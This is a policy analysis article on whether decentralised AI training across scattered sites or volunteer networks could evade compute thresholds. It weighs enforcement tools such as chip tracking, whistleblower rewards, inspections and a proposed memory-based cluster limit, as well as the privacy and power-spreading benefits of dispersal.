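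Chip tracking works particularly well against dispersed training because scattered machines are less efficient, so the developer has to obtain more of them. If many registered chips stopped reporting their locations at once, that would be a warning. Rahman also mentions licences that a chip would have to renew periodically to keep working. Most chips already in use lack the features needed for location checks or licences.

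Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. A scattered pool needs people to buy, install and repair machines at every site, and any of them could report it. Rahman suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting violations of chip export rules, and Rahman would also reward reports of unauthorised training. The argument is weaker for runs just above the treaty's limit, because a small run needs few sites and few staff.

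Inspecting one site could produce evidence that leads to the others. Rahman cites American and Russian checks on each other's nuclear facilities, which allowed for 18 inspections a year. He advises inspecting suspected sites at the same time, since training with methods like Decoupled DiLoCo can continue after some machines are lost. Investigators could also trace payments, as they do in money-laundering cases, because a large training run would require purchases worth millions or even billions of dollars.

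### The memory threshold

The most original recommendation is to count memory as well as speed. Existing and proposed rules define a large cluster by its computing speed, but a group of chips can be slow for its size and still hold a very large model. Rahman would require registration of any cluster with more processing power or more high-speed memory than 16 H100s. At 80 gigabytes per H100, the memory limit would be 1,280 gigabytes.

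A developer who stayed under both limits would have to either train a model small enough for each site, which wastes much of the computation, or split the model between sites and send intermediate results over the internet, which is slow and requires compression that harms quality. Rahman estimates that the change would require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality and raise the cost of an illicit run of 10²⁵ FLOP by roughly 50%. MIRI said in an earlier summary of the work that the cost would nearly double.

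An increase of 50% would not stop a determined government or a rich company. The extra sites matter more, because each one adds purchases, staff and a location that inspectors might find.

Rahman expects little inconvenience for ordinary users, since a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of memory. But eight of the newer B200 GPUs, the minimum for joining Covenant-72B, have the processing power of about 18 H100s, so their owners would have to register even under the treaty's original definition. As chips improve, limits defined in terms of the H100 will apply to smaller and smaller groups of chips.

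### How far to trust the simulator

Nobody has trained a model the way Rahman simulates at close to the sizes that concern him. He takes his main efficiency estimates from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, and extends them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B, the largest real run he could compare with, used less than a twentieth of the European computation threshold.

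The simulator performed well in that comparison. The Covenant-72B run compressed its updates about nine times as much as Rahman had originally assumed, with little apparent harm, and he revised his figure. But this was a single run with about 17 contributors per round, so it is weak evidence about pools with hundreds of copies.

Some of his other assumptions favour the evader. He assumes a secret developer could find enough good text, would be willing to train for up to two years, and would lose no time to late or broken machines. If splitting a model between sites harms it as much as his cautious estimates suggest, the largest pools would produce models only as good as those trained with about half the computation his main figures imply. Rahman is confident that dispersed training can cross the thresholds, but much less confident about how good the resulting models would be, especially above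 10²⁶ FLOP. That seems right, since the thresholds are based on the number of operations used in training, regardless of how good the resulting model is.

### Three kinds of developer

| Developer | Capable models? | Hidden? | Impossible to halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company with several sites | Yes | No | No |
| Open volunteer network | Well behind the leaders so far | No | Not yet |
| State acting in secret | Probably, at extra cost | Possibly | Only for outsiders |

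Spreading a run across several sites gives a large company little protection from regulation. The smallest of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's imagined network would have had about as much power as Colossus, which had twice the computing speed that triggered a report under Executive Order 14110, so each site would have had to file its own report. The European and Californian thresholds apply to the whole run, however many sites it uses. A regulator would still have to check the company's figure for total computation, as it would if the company used one site. Ball did not expect the leading companies to hide their training and worried instead about "some other actor".

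An open volunteer network is hard to keep secret because it has to attract strangers. But its small contributors fall below the thresholds for clusters, which leaves regulators with only the thresholds for training. Covenant-72B would have needed about 21 times as much computation to reach the European training threshold and about 208 times as much to reach California's. If the largest training run on such a network keeps growing fivefold a year, it will pass the European threshold around the start of 2028 and California's in mid-2029. If it grew 20-fold a year, it would pass them in spring 2027 and early 2028.

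These dates are rough, but they fall well before the early 2030s, when volunteer networks would catch up with the leading companies if Epoch AI's trends continued. Fixed thresholds could therefore apply to volunteers while they are still far behind. A government can hold a run's coordinator responsible, but if there is none, it would have to pursue the contributors one by one. Epoch AI concludes that such projects limit which models governments can regulate, at least where enforcement depends on large data centres.

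These rules are hardest to enforce against a state acting in secret, which can exempt itself from its own laws, keep inspectors out and punish informants. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes "low" against states because a programme run by one country cannot easily reach insiders in another government's secret project. The state behind the project could stop the run at any time, but other countries could not simply order it to. A state might not need to disperse its chips, since it could put them in a military site or underground. Dispersal would give it another way to hide, but would require more chips and more people.

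That drawback matters most to a country that has to import its chips, because other governments can count what it buys, and less to one that makes its own, as China does. MIRI thinks its measures together would make a secret network highly unlikely to survive. Rahman's paper is more cautious. It says no single tool would defeat a determined state, but that in combination the tools would make monitoring possible again. The combination depends on countries agreeing to registration and inspections, so it offers little protection against a state that refuses both.

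### What dispersal could be good for

People who build these networks do not usually want to hide anything. One benefit they hope for is access to private data. Kryś and colleagues cite conversations, car sensor readings and security-camera footage, which owners are reluctant to hand to an AI company. If training took place where the data is stored, each owner could improve a shared model and send out only the changes to its parameters. Countries could also cooperate on a model without sending their citizens' data abroad.

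Keeping data on its owner's machine does not make it completely private, because the updates shared during training can reveal information about it. *Biscotti* (2018), a design for peer-to-peer training, added random noise to hide individual records, but too much noise makes a model worse.

Privacy also makes cheating harder to detect. Covenant-72B's validator could check whether participants had trained on their assigned text because the text was public and the validator had a copy. It could not have done this with a hospital's patient records. Hospitals that already trust one another could manage without the check, but a network open to anyone could not safely skip it.

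Supporters of decentralised training also hope it will spread power more widely. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that if ordinary computers can do useful parts of the training, networks of small participants could build capable models without giant data centres. Fair Observer's opinion piece *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) suggests that the winner of the AI race may not be a country. It also says that every major objection to the approach has been overcome, including the one about scale. That claim is hard to reconcile with a thousandfold gap in computation.

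Spreading out the machines doesn't necessarily spread out control. Covenant-72B's contributors needed equipment that few individuals can afford, and its validator determined whose work counted. Large companies can use the same methods to link their own sites, so the technology could even strengthen them. Kryś and colleagues expect those companies to stay ahead, but they also think that cheap, collectively owned models could keep people and countries from depending entirely on the companies.

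This benefit is harder to separate from the risk than privacy is. *BlockTrain* describes decentralised training as a direct attack on the bottleneck that makes compute governance possible, so spreading power successfully would also weaken a government's ability to stop a dangerous project. For now, the thresholds in force leave room for both spreading power and keeping that ability, because every published run on contributed machines has been well below them. The MIRI treaty would leave much less room, because the largest of those runs would have needed approval.
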